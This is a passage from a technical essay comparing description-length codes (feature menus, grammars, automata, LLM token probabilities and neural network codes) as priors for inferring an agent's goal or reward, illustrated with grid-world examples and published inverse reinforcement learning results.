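The result also becomes weaker. Turner and Tadepalli consider a learning algorithm that can explore three more rooms and find a sword there. They assume that the weights are positive and all different. If the trained agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping those two weights makes the agent leave. This shows only that at least as many arrangements of the weights make the agent leave as make it stay. The large factor $n$ came from counting screens one by one. Any claim that "most" goals have some property therefore depends on the choice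 of language, which determines how many goals of each kind there are to count.

### Four balloons against a table of reflexes

In the grid world of Orseau and colleagues, the named features are four coloured balloons, and specifying one takes 2 bits. The rival explanation is a device, a table that assigns one of four moves to each of 24 contexts. A context combines what is in front of the device (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons) with its last move. There are $4^{24}$ possible tables, so specifying one takes 48 bits.

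The device score in the experiments is lower than this suggests, because it averages over tables and counts only contexts that occur. The first move in a context adds 2 bits. Repeating that move in the same context adds 1.32 bits the first time, 1 bit the second, 0.81 bits the third, and so on.

Orseau and colleagues drew several trajectories by hand and scored each under both explanations. Converted from natural logarithms to bits, the results are:

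| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| turns whenever it faces a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 |

(For the wall-follower, the posterior probabilities in the paper don't match these scores, but they also strongly favour the device.)

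The agent explanation takes 43.7 bits in the switching case because it uses a richer language that lets the goal change along the way. With one fixed goal, it takes 132.9 bits for the same trajectory, more than the device explanation. For the random walk, both explanations are longer than a plain list of moves, which takes 200 bits at 2 bits per move. These totals count only visited contexts. Counting the full table would shrink the device's lead on the circular run from 28.1 bits to at most 6.1.

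On the straight run, the agent explanation leads by 9.9 bits. Each doubling of an evenly weighted menu of goals adds one bit to the description of every goal, so if the new goals explained nothing, the lead would last until the menu had about 3,800 entries. The conclusion that this system is an agent is therefore fairly robust to the length of the menu. The verdict on the wall-follower is more fragile. Orseau and colleagues admit that one may be tempted to say "it wants to avoid walls", but that goal isn't on the menu, so the agent explanation could not use it.

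### Building the features

Researchers have tried to rely less on hand-picked features by starting with a large stock of simple ones and letting an algorithm combine them. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) form logical conjunctions, such as "row 5 and column 2". Their algorithm, FIRL, starts with no combined features. It alternates between finding a reward over the whole state space that is consistent with the demonstrations and looking for a small regression tree that reproduces that reward. A regression tree maps a state to a number through a series of yes/no questions. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this as a search for a minimal tree, so the size of the tree serves as a description length.

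On the grid, such a tree can be encoded with one bit per node to mark it as a question or an answer, 4 bits per question to choose among the 16 row and column features, and one bit per answer to give its value, 0 or 1. D takes 9 bits, A takes 16, and C takes at most 58. Because trees allow conjunctions, they can express A and C with the same menu of features that excluded them before. They can also express B, but a tree that tests for the even rows and then the even columns has 24 questions and takes 170 bits, more than twice as many as the plain table.

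In a simulation of highway driving, Levine and colleagues compared FIRL with methods that weight all the supplied features. For a law-abiding expert, FIRL mispredicted 22.9% of actions, compared with 27.0% for maximum margin planning, 38.6% for an earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng, and 42.7% for random choice. The difference was clearer in average speed, which was 2.41 for the expert, 2.31 for FIRL, and about 1.06 for both maximum margin planning and the Abbeel and Ng algorithm. Levine and colleagues attribute the difference to the large number of irrelevant features. FIRL still depends on hand-made components, and *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) argues that it is unsuitable for continuous state spaces and requires a reward that can be expressed with conjunctions.

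Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the preference for few, short features into an explicit prior. Each simple feature in a conjunction is equally likely to appear as it is or negated, so specifying which takes one bit. A second part of the prior favours using few of the simple features. A third part, the Indian buffet process, assigns them to conjunctions without fixing the number of conjunctions in advance. The weights have a separate prior, so the first term of the total score splits into one part for the features and one for the weights.

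Choi and Kim first tested their method on a 32 by 32 grid with coloured objects. The true reward was 1 near objects of both of two particular colours, −2 near the first colour only, and 0 elsewhere. Two conjunctions are enough to express this reward. Choi and Kim's method found four, and FIRL found 21. FIRL found more because its tree puts each state under exactly one conjunction, while Choi and Kim's conjunctions can overlap.

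A reward made of nine weighted conjunctions of features predicted 86.2% of turns correctly on 500 trips by San Francisco taxi drivers, through a network of 20,531 road segments. The shortest path predicted 77.1%, and a Bayesian method that gave a weight to every simple feature predicted 85.0%. The gain over the Bayesian method is small, and the main benefit of the conjunctions is that a person can read the reward. For instance, the heaviest penalty is on hard left turns. The learned expression isn't the shortest one, though, because one conjunction requires a highway that is "not a secondary street", and no segment in the data can be both. A length computed from the expression would therefore be only an upper limit on the length of the reward.

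*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) learns a smooth nonlinear function of the features instead of explicit conjunctions. It also learns the relevance of each feature, and balances the function's simplicity against its fit to the actions. On the coloured grid, this method did about as well as Choi and Kim's when the demonstrations were optimal and worse when they were noisy. It does not produce a short formula whose length can be counted.

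More recent methods rely less on an expert to supply the features. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) builds a reward from a small number of nonlinear functions of the states in expert trajectories, without a predefined set of relevant features. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generate candidate features as polynomials of the state variables, then select among them.

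Describing a generated menu takes only as many bits as describing the rule that generates it. On the grid, the rule "all products of row and column up to degree two" gives six features, including the constant. Weighting four of them gives the reward −row² + 10·row − column² + 4·column, which peaks at (5,2) and falls away on all sides. This reward takes 26.7 bits with 5 bits per weight and leads the agent to A's cell from anywhere on the board, but the menu still cannot express C.

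## Programs, automata and logical formulas

A rule that generates a menu of features can also generate whole reward functions. Such a rule is a grammar, a set of *productions* that each fill one kind of gap in an unfinished expression. To turn a grammar into a code, give every production a probability, so that the productions competing for the same gap have probabilities that add up to 1. The prior probability of an expression is the product of the probabilities of the productions that build it, so its length is a sum:

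$$L = \sum_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}.$$

Halving the probability of a production adds one bit each time an expression uses it.

A language for the grid could have eight equally likely symbols, each taking 3 bits: "row", "col", "const", "+", "=", "and", "or" and "mod2". The symbols "row" and "col" stand for the coordinates of the agent's cell. A number from 0 to 7 follows "const" and takes another 3 bits. The symbol "mod2" gives the remainder after division by 2, and "=" gives 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. The symbols "and" and "or" also give 1 or 0, treating any nonzero number as true. The value of the whole expression is the reward.

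Writing each operator before its arguments, as in "= row const 7", gives a prefix code, because a reader can always tell when the expression is complete. The code's Kraft sum is the probability $q$ that randomly chosen symbols ever complete an expression. Three of the eight symbols complete one immediately, "mod2" needs one more expression, and the other four need two, so $q = (3 + q + 4q^2)/8$. The Kraft sum is the smaller solution, 3/4. The remaining 1/4 is the probability that the symbols never complete an expression. Dividing each expression's probability by 3/4 would shorten every length by 0.42 bits.

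| Reward | Expression | Symbols | Numbers | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | mod2(row + col) | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| D | row = 7 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| only (0,0) | row + col = 0 | 5 | 1 | 18 |
| A | row = 5 and col = 2 | 7 | 2 | 27 |
| C | four clauses like A's, joined by "or" | 31 | 8 | 117 |

B took 66.7 bits as a list and now ties with D for the shortest description. On a 16 by 16 grid, B still takes 12 bits, and D takes 13 because its row number needs 4 bits.

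C takes 117 bits in the grammar, nearly twice as many as in the plain table and more than four times as many as in the sparse list. An observer can limit this excess by combining languages, with one extra bit to show whether a list or an expression follows. C then takes 26.3 bits, and A, B and D each take 13 bits.

The corner goal in the table gives reward only at (0,0). Its list is exactly as long as A's, but its expression in the grammar is nine bits shorter, because (0,0) is the only cell whose coordinates add up to 0. Those nine bits give prior odds of 512 to 1 in favor of the corner goal, though the two goals differ only in where the cell is.

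### Searching for a shorter expression

B and D certainly take 12 bits, because none of the language's 38 expressions of 9 bits or fewer represents either reward. A might have a shorter expression than the one in the table. A computer could check this by trying every shorter expression, of which there are at most 16.8 million.

C takes at most 96 bits, but the shorter expressions can't all be tried because there could be up to $2^{93}$ of them. The 96-bit expression picks out (0,6) and (6,0) together with "row + col = 6 and (row and col) = 0", since they are the only cells whose coordinates add up to 6 and include a 0. This takes 39 bits, while two separate clauses take 57. It picks out (2,1) in 24 bits instead of 27 with "col and (col = (row = 2))", where the inner equation has the value 1 only in row 2.

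Searching for the shortest description in a rich language usually gives only an upper bound on its length. A comparison of two goals then depends partly on how hard someone searched. Fifteen minutes of work by hand shortened the description of C by 21 bits, although neither C nor the language had changed.

### Which primitives to include

The eight symbols were an arbitrary choice. The next table gives the shortest expressions found under three alternatives.

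| Reward | Eight symbols | "mod2" removed | "cell" added | Typed grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 | 27 | 9.2 | 20 |
| B | 12 | 117 | 12.7 | 8 |
| C | 96 | 96 | 46.2 | 79 |
| D | 12 | 12 | 12.5 | 9 |

If "mod2" is removed and its codeword is left unused, B drops from joint first place to last. B can still be expressed as the cells where "row is 1, 3, 5 or 7" has the same truth value as "col is 0, 2, 4 or 6", but this takes 117 bits.

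Adding a ninth symbol, "cell", which is followed directly by two coordinates, makes A the shortest. Each symbol now takes 3.17 bits, so B and D become slightly longer even though they don't use "cell".

In the typed grammar, some gaps accept only truth values ("=", "and", "or", "mod2") and others only numbers ("row", "col", "const", "+"). Each gap has four possible productions, so specifying one takes 2 bits. The grammar no longer assigns probability to ill-typed expressions such as "row and 7", and B's description is one bit shorter than D's.

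These differences can decide which goal an observer attributes. Suppose an agent starts at (7,7), moves up twice and then left five times, which brings it to (5,2). If it is heading for (5,2), its first two moves cost one bit each and the other five cost nothing, since left was the only optimal move. If it is heading for (0,0), all seven moves cost one bit. The behaviour favours A by 5 bits. With the eight symbols, and with the expressions found so far, the prior favours the corner by 9 bits, so the observer still bets on the corner at 16 to 1. With "cell" added, both goals are equally long, and the same walk gives odds of 32 to 1 for A. (If the agent then stays at (5,2), it rules out the corner for any observer who assumes perfect rationality.)

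A language can also acquire "cell" as part of a library, a collection of definitions that later expressions can reuse. If defining "cell" takes about 27 bits, C takes about 73 bits with the definition included, well below 96. A on its own would take 36 bits, more than without the definition. The definition shortens the total from its second use, whether both uses are in one reward or in the goals of two agents. Building the library into the language without counting its length hides some of the description length, as adjusting a feature menu does.

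To find out which primitives people use, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, ran large experiments in which people learned concepts defined by rules, and compared the learning curves with the predictions of different sets of primitives. The best fit combined a rich set of Boolean operations with quantifiers such as "all" and "some" that range over objects but not over sets of objects. A minimal set containing only "not both" can express every Boolean operation, but it gives many ordinary concepts long expressions. The results are good evidence about which goals a person would find simple, but they don't show that the agent's own goal is short in the same language.

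### Goals that depend on history

None of these expressions can describe an agent that goes back and forth between opposite corners, because they depend only on the agent's current cell. An automaton adds memory in the form of a few internal states, with transitions between them that depend on what happens in the environment.

An automaton with two internal states can represent the patrol. It moves to the second state when the agent reaches (7,7), moves back to the first when the agent reaches (0,0), and gives a reward of 1 at each change. In the eight-symbol language, the two conditions take 27 and 18 bits. Each transition also takes one bit for its start state and one for its end state. The number of states and the number of transitions take 3 bits each, in the code that uses $2\log_2 k + 1$ bits for a number $k$. The whole automaton takes 55 bits.

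The alternative is to include the relevant history in the environment's states. For the patrol, this would only double the number of states. But an observer who does not yet know which events matter would have to record all of them, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time.

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) uses temporal logic formulas instead. In its example, a robot must reach a yellow recharging tile without touching red lava. If it steps in blue water, it must also visit a brown drying tile before it recharges. The formulas combine colours with operators such as "historically" (at every step so far), "once" (at some step so far) and "since".

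A reward on states can lead to the wrong behaviour when the environment changes. In one example, an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning method found weights for lava, recharging and being wet that led to the right behaviour with a discount factor of 0.69. Removing one recharging tile while keeping the same reward made the best route run through the lava. A formula that forbids the red lava tiles still forbids them on the altered grid.

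The grammar generates 930 candidate formulas, all with the same prior probability, so each takes 9.9 bits regardless of its length. Encoding the grammar productions used to build each formula would distinguish between them. If all the productions for a nonterminal are equally likely, "the robot has never been on red" takes 6.6 bits. A stranger rule, that the robot must be wet whenever it enters lava, takes 14.2 bits, which makes it 192 times less probable.

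To choose between formulas, the method compares how often the demonstrations satisfy a formula with how often random actions would. If all five demonstrations satisfy it and random behaviour does so with probability $p$, the formula gains $5 \log_2 (1/p)$ bits. The search needed the random success rate for only 172 of the formulas and took about 95 seconds. It found exactly the missing rule, that the robot must not recharge while wet. (As printed, the grammar does not allow "once" inside a conjunction, where the winning formula has it, so the grammar in use must have been slightly larger.)

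When one formula implies another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, this score is always at least as good for the narrower formula. In a richer language, a formula that only the five demonstrated paths satisfy would have the best score, which would bring back the copying reward. The small grammar prevents this because it cannot express such a formula.

### Searching over automata

In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues later allowed finite automata of any size over the colours. Here the score does include the description length. The encoding lists the number of internal states $n$, the accepting states (those in which the task counts as done) and the $m$ transitions that change the state. A colour with no listed transition leaves the state unchanged and adds nothing to the length.

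Describing each transition means specifying a starting state, a colour and a destination, so $m$ transitions among $n$ states take on the order of $m \log n$ bits. With four states and four colours, each transition takes 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 bits. The rule about water requires a "wet" state and about four transitions: one that enters the state on blue, one that leaves it on brown, and two that lead to failure on red and yellow. These transitions take about 24 bits in total, so the rule is worth including only if it makes the demonstrations roughly 24 bits less surprising.

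The method adds size in bits to surprise in nats without converting the units, and treats the sum as a negative natural logarithm of probability. Each bit of size therefore counts 1.44 times as much as it would if size were converted to nats. Converting it could change which automaton scores best when the scores are close.

The search cannot follow a gradient from one automaton to the next, so it works through examples. It looks for a path that would make the demonstrations less surprising if it were reclassified from a success to a failure or the reverse. In one demonstration, for instance, the agent slips into the water and then detours to the drying tile, which makes more sense if going straight to the recharging tile would have failed. The search adds that direct path to its list of failures, generates the 20 smallest automata that agree with the list, and picks one at random with a strong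 preference for small ones. It then repeats these steps.

The experiments used an 8 by 8 grid where wind pushes the agent down with probability 1/32. In the first experiment, the learner saw two complete demonstrations and could choose any automaton over the four colours. In the second, it saw a single unfinished demonstration but could choose only from automata that already required recharging and avoiding lava.

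In both experiments, the best automaton included the rule about drying off. In the first, the total dropped sharply at iteration 15, when the search found that one kind of tile led to permanent failure. The second search found a probable automaton in fewer than six iterations. Both searches found better automata than two baselines, one that tried automata in order of size and one that chose at random where to change the examples. The first experiment took 542 seconds, against 617 and 764 for the baselines, and the second took 353, against 820 and 464.

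Some of the simplicity in these results comes from choices about which goals are easy to express, and the size of an automaton doesn't include those choices. The researchers removed white tiles from the examples and reduced each run of one colour to a single tile, which favours automata that don't count steps. They report that the random baseline needed both changes. They also gave the second learner two of the rules in advance.

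The learned automata also differed from the true one in what they allowed after certain visits. Many of the alternatives had exactly the same total because they led to the same behaviour on this grid within the 15-step planning horizon. If the grid had contained no lava, no demonstration could have taught the learner to avoid it, and whether it did so would have depended on the prior.

### Games that people made up

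In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent goals in the form of single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom. In a typical game, the player throws balls into a bin, perhaps from a particular spot. The researchers translated 98 of the games by hand into a language based on the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for planning problems. Each program takes a record of someone's play and returns a score.

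Ignoring which objects are involved, the researchers counted 126 different structures in the games. The five most common account for 47.5% of all occurrences, while 63 structures occur only once, percentages that imply about 525 occurrences in total. A code with equal-length codewords would use 7.0 bits for each structure. A code fitted to the frequencies would use 3.1 bits for the most common structure, which describes an object moving while nobody holds it, and about 9.0 bits for each structure that occurs once. A code learned from human goals therefore gives a familiar game a shorter description than an unusual game of the same size.

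Davidson and colleagues chose between goals using a trained score rather than description length. They trained the score to distinguish the human games from 100,352 corrupted versions, in which a program had deleted one part of a game and regrown it at random from the grammar. The score weights 89 features, including the size and depth of the syntax tree and how typical each game's sequences of symbols are. It uses the *mean* log probability of those sequences. A code length would use the sum, so that every extra symbol makes the code longer.

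The researchers also fitted the production probabilities of a plain grammar to the human games and drew new games from it. These had low scores and covered little of the range of possible games. The grammar picks an object without regard to what the player has to do with it. Participants threw balls and stacked blocks, and nobody asked for a stack of balls, but the grammar can give "stack" and "ball" short codes separately, which gives the combination a short code too. The researchers' own model also did much worse when they removed the features that check whether anyone had managed such actions in the recorded play.

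A hundred judges rated human games and games generated by the full model. Generated games with the same general make-up as a human game did not differ significantly from human games on any of seven measures, including fun and human-likeness. The judges found the other generated games less human-like and harder to understand. Games with higher scores seemed more human-like but less creative. The researchers propose using goal programs as a prior for inferring people's goals from behaviour, but have not yet tested this. Inferring that someone has an original goal would require unusually strong evidence under such a prior.

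### Rewards written by language models

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) infers rewards as Python code. A language model writes a first set of reward functions from expert demonstrations and a random agent's paths. It then revises them repeatedly, using the states that each function scored wrongly. A fitness measure selects the functions that give high values to expert states and low values to others. In some experiments, an agent also trains on the best reward, and its paths become new negative examples.

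In a set of 20 maze tasks, eight expert demonstrations per task were enough to find rewards that separated all the expert states in the test data from the others. An agent trained on a single reward evolved for all the tasks together succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for an agent trained on the true reward. A standard imitation method with 2,000 demonstrations per task reached 31%.

The fitness measure does not include length, so a shorter program has no advantage over a longer one when both separate the examples perfectly. The length of the source code would also be a poor measure of the goal's description length. One of the published rewards, for example, contains a table of colour codes, several functions for reading the instruction, comments, and a bonus for being near the target. The bonus helps an agent learn, but it makes the program longer than a plain test for success.

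The failures suggest that a length penalty would not always help. In a task with two doors, the model often proposed a reward that ignored the order in which the agent had to open them. In a sorting task, it sometimes proposed a reward for picking up and dropping both objects, wherever they landed. Both rewards leave out a condition, so they could well be shorter than the correct ones, and a length penalty would then favour them. Sapora and colleagues recommend supplying an example of the wrong behaviour, which corrects the error.

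Over many revisions, the model also built up a library of functions for the maze rewards. It created many new functions in the first ten generations and after that mostly reused old ones. It rewrote the code around generation 30, and a function that summarises goals, little used until then, became one of the most heavily used. This resembles the "cell" definition, which saves more bits than it takes to define when several goals share it. But Sapora and colleagues count calls and modules, not bits, so their figures don't measure how much the library shortened the rewards.

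### Agents as programs

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) infers a program for the agent itself, such as "move left until you hit a wall, then right", rather than a reward function. Orseau and colleagues would call these programs devices. For such a routine, a program that specifies the actions directly may be shorter than a reward function plus a description of how the agent plans.

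The stated aim is to find the smallest program that takes the same actions as the agent, but program size affects the result only indirectly. A language model is prompted to write concise code and produces up to 30 candidate programs. Each program's weight is its prior probability times the probability of the observed actions, with a small allowance for errors. The prior is the probability that the language model assigned to the program's text.

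The method's best version predicted 52% of the actions of ten scripted agents in a grid world over the next ten steps, compared with 34% for a language model asked to predict them directly. For people acting out the same scripts, the figures were 33% and 18%.

In an appendix, Jha and colleagues report that shorter programs, measured in characters, were associated with higher accuracy, which they take as support for Occam's razor. But the comparison varies the number of candidate programs, and a larger pool could independently improve accuracy and change the average length. Characters are also a crude unit, since renaming a variable changes the count. One sample program uses 66 lines to pick a random move unless the agent is standing on a block.

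The researchers also varied how strictly the programs had to take the form of automata. In their analysis, a moderate amount of structure did best on human play, but with the main language model the three levels scored 30%, 31% and 30%, well within the margin of error. In a household simulator, the strictest form did worst with one language model and best with another. The best representation language for an agent may therefore depend on who or what writes the programs.

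### A language model's probability as a length

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. The probability of a whole program or sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and its length in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of that product. This is a grammar code in which every token is a production whose probability depends on everything before it. If each text ends with an end marker, this is a prefix code.

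A program's description length under a model's token probabilities can differ greatly from its number of characters. A program of 60 tokens with probability 1/2 each takes 60 bits, while one of 20 tokens with probability 1/16 each takes 80. Standard headings and repeated variable names add very few bits because they are easy to predict. The model can also learn patterns that a simple grammar misses, such as that people throw balls and stack blocks.

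Jha and colleagues compute the program's prior with the agent's past actions already in the prompt, then multiply by the probability of those same actions, so the evidence counts twice. Nobody could decode the program without first having the actions it is supposed to explain. On the grid, if the prompt lists the agent's action in each of the 64 cells, a program that repeats the list may need almost no bits beyond those for a few lines of code. The 148.6 bits for the list itself should count toward the program's length, but they are left out because the list is in the prompt. The method can still predict well, but its prior cannot serve as the first half of the total score. For the prior to give a proper length, the prompt should describe the grid and the available actions but leave out what the agent did.

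Even then, the prompt's wording and the model's training are both part of the language. A goal that is common in published code will have a shorter description than an equally simple new one. Sapora and colleagues designed three new maze tasks because the model might have seen the public ones. In two of them, even agents trained on the true reward almost always failed. In the third, where the goal was to open the door that matches a key, agents trained on the inferred reward succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward. This gap would fit a prior that favours familiar goals, but one task is weak evidence, and the experiment did not measure description lengths.

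The model also divides a goal's probability among its paraphrases. "Stay in the last row", "remain in row 7" and a Python function can all express D. If a goal has 1,000 equally likely wordings, each wording is about 10 bits longer than the length computed from their combined probability. Scoring only one sentence per goal therefore overestimates the description length of goals that can be worded in many ways. Sampling many texts from the model and adding up the counts of those that mean the same thing reduces the error, but rare goals may never appear in the sample.

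## Neural reward models

When researchers cannot write down the reward they want, they often train a neural network to compute it from examples or human judgements. The list of the network's weights then specifies the reward function exactly, but the list's size is a poor guide to how complex the goal is.

A small network for the grid takes the row and column numbers as inputs, passes them through 16 hidden units and outputs the reward. Each hidden unit has two input weights, a bias (an added constant) and an output weight, and the output has its own bias. The network therefore has 65 parameters, which take 2,080 bits at 32 bits each. A table stores the same rewards in 64 bits.

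The network takes 2,080 bits for A, for the checkerboard B and for random noise, so its length, like that of the plain table, cannot be used to rank goals. The length also depends on the network's width, rising to 4,128 bits with 32 hidden units even if the extra 16 do nothing. Many lists of weights also compute the same function, since swapping two hidden units changes the list but not the output.

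### Pruning and rounding the weights

One remedy is to remove the weights that hardly affect the output (pruning) and store the others with fewer bits (quantising). Suppose each hidden unit outputs its weighted sum when that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. A single unit that computes row − 6 is then enough for D, because row − 6 is positive only in row 7, where it equals 1. The network's three non-zero parameters are an input weight of 1, a bias of −6 and an output weight of 1.

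The code for linear rewards also works for a pruned network, with the 65 parameters in place of the feature menu and 5 bits for each value, which allows whole numbers from −16 to 15. For D this takes

$$\log_2 66 + \log_2\binom{65}{3} + 3 \times 5 = 36.5 \text{ bits}.$$

The next table gives the lengths of networks built by hand for all four rewards.

| Reward | Hidden units | Non-zero parameters | Pruned network | Sparse list |
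|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 12 | 107.9 | 12.0 |
| B | 14 | 55 | 318.4 | 66.7 |
| C | 10 | 40 | 265.2 | 25.3 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 36.5 | 38.1 |

The three units for A form a narrow ridge along the line 4 × column − 3 × row = −7, and (5,2) is the only cell on that line. The output of the network for B zigzags between 0 and 1 as row plus column increases, with one unit for each bend. Networks with shorter descriptions may exist, so all these lengths are upper limits.

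D's network is slightly shorter than its list, while the other three networks are longer than the plain table. B and D tied at 12 bits in the eight-symbol grammar, but B's network is almost nine times as long as D's. Goals at the edge of the board also have short descriptions. One unit is enough to reward the corner (0,0) and nowhere else, which takes 45.4 bits, 62.5 fewer than A's network. In the grammar, the corner's description was only nine bits shorter than A's.

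Another remedy is to train the weights along only a few directions. If Alice wants to send Bob the reward function, they can use a shared random seed to generate a starting point for the weights and, say, four random directions in the 65-dimensional weight space. Alice then trains only the distance to move in each direction. At 8 bits per distance, she sends 32 bits instead of 2,080.

Thirty-two bits can distinguish at most $2^{32}$ reward functions, so this language can express at most one in 4.3 billion of the possible 0/1 rewards, and the seed determines which ones. If Alice tries 1,024 seeds to find one that suits her goal, she needs another 10 bits to tell Bob which seed she used.

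### Random weights and the bits-back argument

The network for D uses one of its 16 hidden units and could use any of them, so 16 equally long lists of weights give the same function. Suppose Alice also has an unrelated message for Bob and uses its next four bits to choose the unit. Bob decodes the weights, sees which unit she chose and recovers the four bits. Sending the weights took 36.5 bits, but this also sent four bits of the other message, so by the bits-back argument D itself took only 32.5 bits.

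The variational code applies the same idea to precision. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution $\alpha$ over weights. Alice fits a second distribution $\beta$, usually a bell curve for each weight, which is narrow where the exact value matters and wide where it does not. She then

1. draws a list of weights from $\beta$, using bits of the unrelated message as her source of randomness;
2. sends those weights in the code that matches $\alpha$;
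3. sends the data, here the 64 rewards, in the code that matches the network's predictions.

Bob decodes the weights and the rewards, repeats Alice's fitting procedure to find $\beta$, and works out which message bits produced the weights. On average, the net length is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \text{expected bits for the data given the weights}.$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log_2(\beta/\alpha)$ over weights drawn from $\beta$. If the prior for a weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\beta$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 1/16, the weight takes 4.0 bits. Halving the standard deviation adds about one bit. A weight that has no effect on the output can keep its prior distribution and takes no bits, so unused units no longer add to the network's description length.

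As with a feature menu, adjusting the prior to suit the goal hides part of the description. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) counts this part by using an *adaptive* variational code, in which Alice first sends the prior's parameters in a code that obeys Kraft's inequality.

### Sending the rewards and training along

In the prequential code, Alice and Bob start with the same untrained network and training procedure, so Alice doesn't need to send any weights. She encodes the first cell's reward using the network's prediction and sends it, and both of them train on that reward. She then encodes the next reward using the updated prediction, and they repeat this for all 64 cells. At the end, Bob has the complete reward function and a trained network identical to Alice's.

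The learner doesn't have to be a network. Laplace's rule only counts frequencies. If $j$ of the $n$ cells so far paid 1, it gives the next cell a probability of $(j+1)/(n+2)$ of paying 1. Over 64 cells the denominators run from 2 to 65. The numerators run from 1 to $k$ for the cells that pay and from 1 to $64-k$ for the others. The probability of the whole sequence is therefore

$$\frac{k!\,(64-k)!}{65!} = \frac{1}{65\binom{64}{k}},$$

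and its length is

$$\log_2 65 + \log_2\binom{64}{k},$$

exactly the length in the sparse code. Sending a list of rewarded cells and counting while sending the whole table are two versions of one language.

A learner that uses more than reward frequencies gives different description lengths. In the table below, one learner applies Laplace's rule separately to odd and even cells. Another assigns probability 1/2 to each possible reward in the first cell, then predicts with probability 3/4 that each later cell has the same reward as the one before it.

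| Reward | Laplace's rule | Odd and even counted separately | Same as last cell, row by row | Same as last cell, column by column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.0 | 15.1 | 30.3 | 30.3 |
| B | 66.7 | 10.1 | 115.9 | 115.9 |
| C | 25.3 | 28.0 | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| D | 38.1 | 40.4 | 28.7 | 50.9 |

Counting odd and even cells separately makes B the shortest of the four. A network that learned the checkerboard pattern early in training would have a similar advantage. If a network initially gave higher probability to neighbouring cells being alike, it would predict B worse than a coin toss until training corrected this. The length also depends on the order in which Alice sends the cells. D takes 28.7 bits row by row and 50.9 column by column. With a real network, the initial weights, the learning rate and the stopping rule also affect the length.

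These choices are part of the representation language. Once Alice and Bob have fixed them, the code assigns a probability to each of the $2^{64}$ possible tables, and these probabilities sum to 1, so the total score can include the code's lengths without adjustment. An observer who tries several architectures and reports the shortest length should add the bits needed to specify which architecture produced it.

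### What the codes achieve on images

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares these codes on two standard sets of labelled images, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs). Bob has the images, and Alice sends him the labels. The lengths are in thousands of bits.

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| list of labels, no network | 199 | 166 |
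| 32-bit weights | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| pruned and compressed weights | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| random subspace | over 9.28 | over 92.8 |
| variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |

(The text of the paper gives 24.1 for the variational code on MNIST. All the figures marked "over" count only the weights and leave out the labels that the network fails to predict.)

Even after pruning and compression, the weights take more bits to encode than the labels they are supposed to help describe. The random subspace gives a shorter description, with 290 dimensions at 32 bits each for MNIST, but the resulting network classifies only 90% of test images correctly. The prequential code is about a fifth as long as the variational code on MNIST and half as long on CIFAR-10. Its networks were also more accurate, classifying 93.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with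 66.5% for the network with the shortest variational code.

The result surprised Blier and Ollivier, because variational training minimises the length of the variational code. They suggest the training may have found a poor $\beta$, or that independent bell curves may fit the ideal distribution badly. They doubt the prior was the cause, since several priors gave similar results. For simple statistical models with plenty of data, two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes have nearly the same length in theory. The theory assumes, among other things, that different weights give different functions, which is false for these networks.

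The prequential code has a weakness too, because a large network may predict badly when it has seen few examples, and the extra bits this adds stay in the total. On CIFAR-10, the best network predicted new labels better than chance after 1,000 images but needed 5,000 to make up for the extra bits from its early predictions. Blier and Ollivier reduced the number of extra bits by switching between models during transmission. The reward function on the grid has only 64 values, so a network might never make up for the extra bits.

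Ordinary training can make a network memorise random labels, but no code can compress most sets of random labels by more than a few bits. After variational training on randomly labelled digits, the weights contained no information and encoding the labels took as many bits as listing them directly, whereas with the true labels about half of the total description length was in the weights.

### How much of the length belongs to the network

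The prequential length covers the data and the network together. To measure the network alone, Blier and Ollivier suggested subtracting from it the number of bits needed to send the same data if Bob already had the trained network. The difference is called the *regret*. On a plot of the prediction loss against the number of examples, the regret is the area between the curve and the final loss.

Recent papers use this subtraction but differ on its reliability. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) takes the area as an estimate of the final model's length. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses a similar estimate but calls it "not rigorous". The estimate relies on a theorem that the length of two objects together equals, up to a constant, the length of the first plus the length of the second given the first. This theorem applies to shortest programs, and a trained network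 may be far from the shortest.

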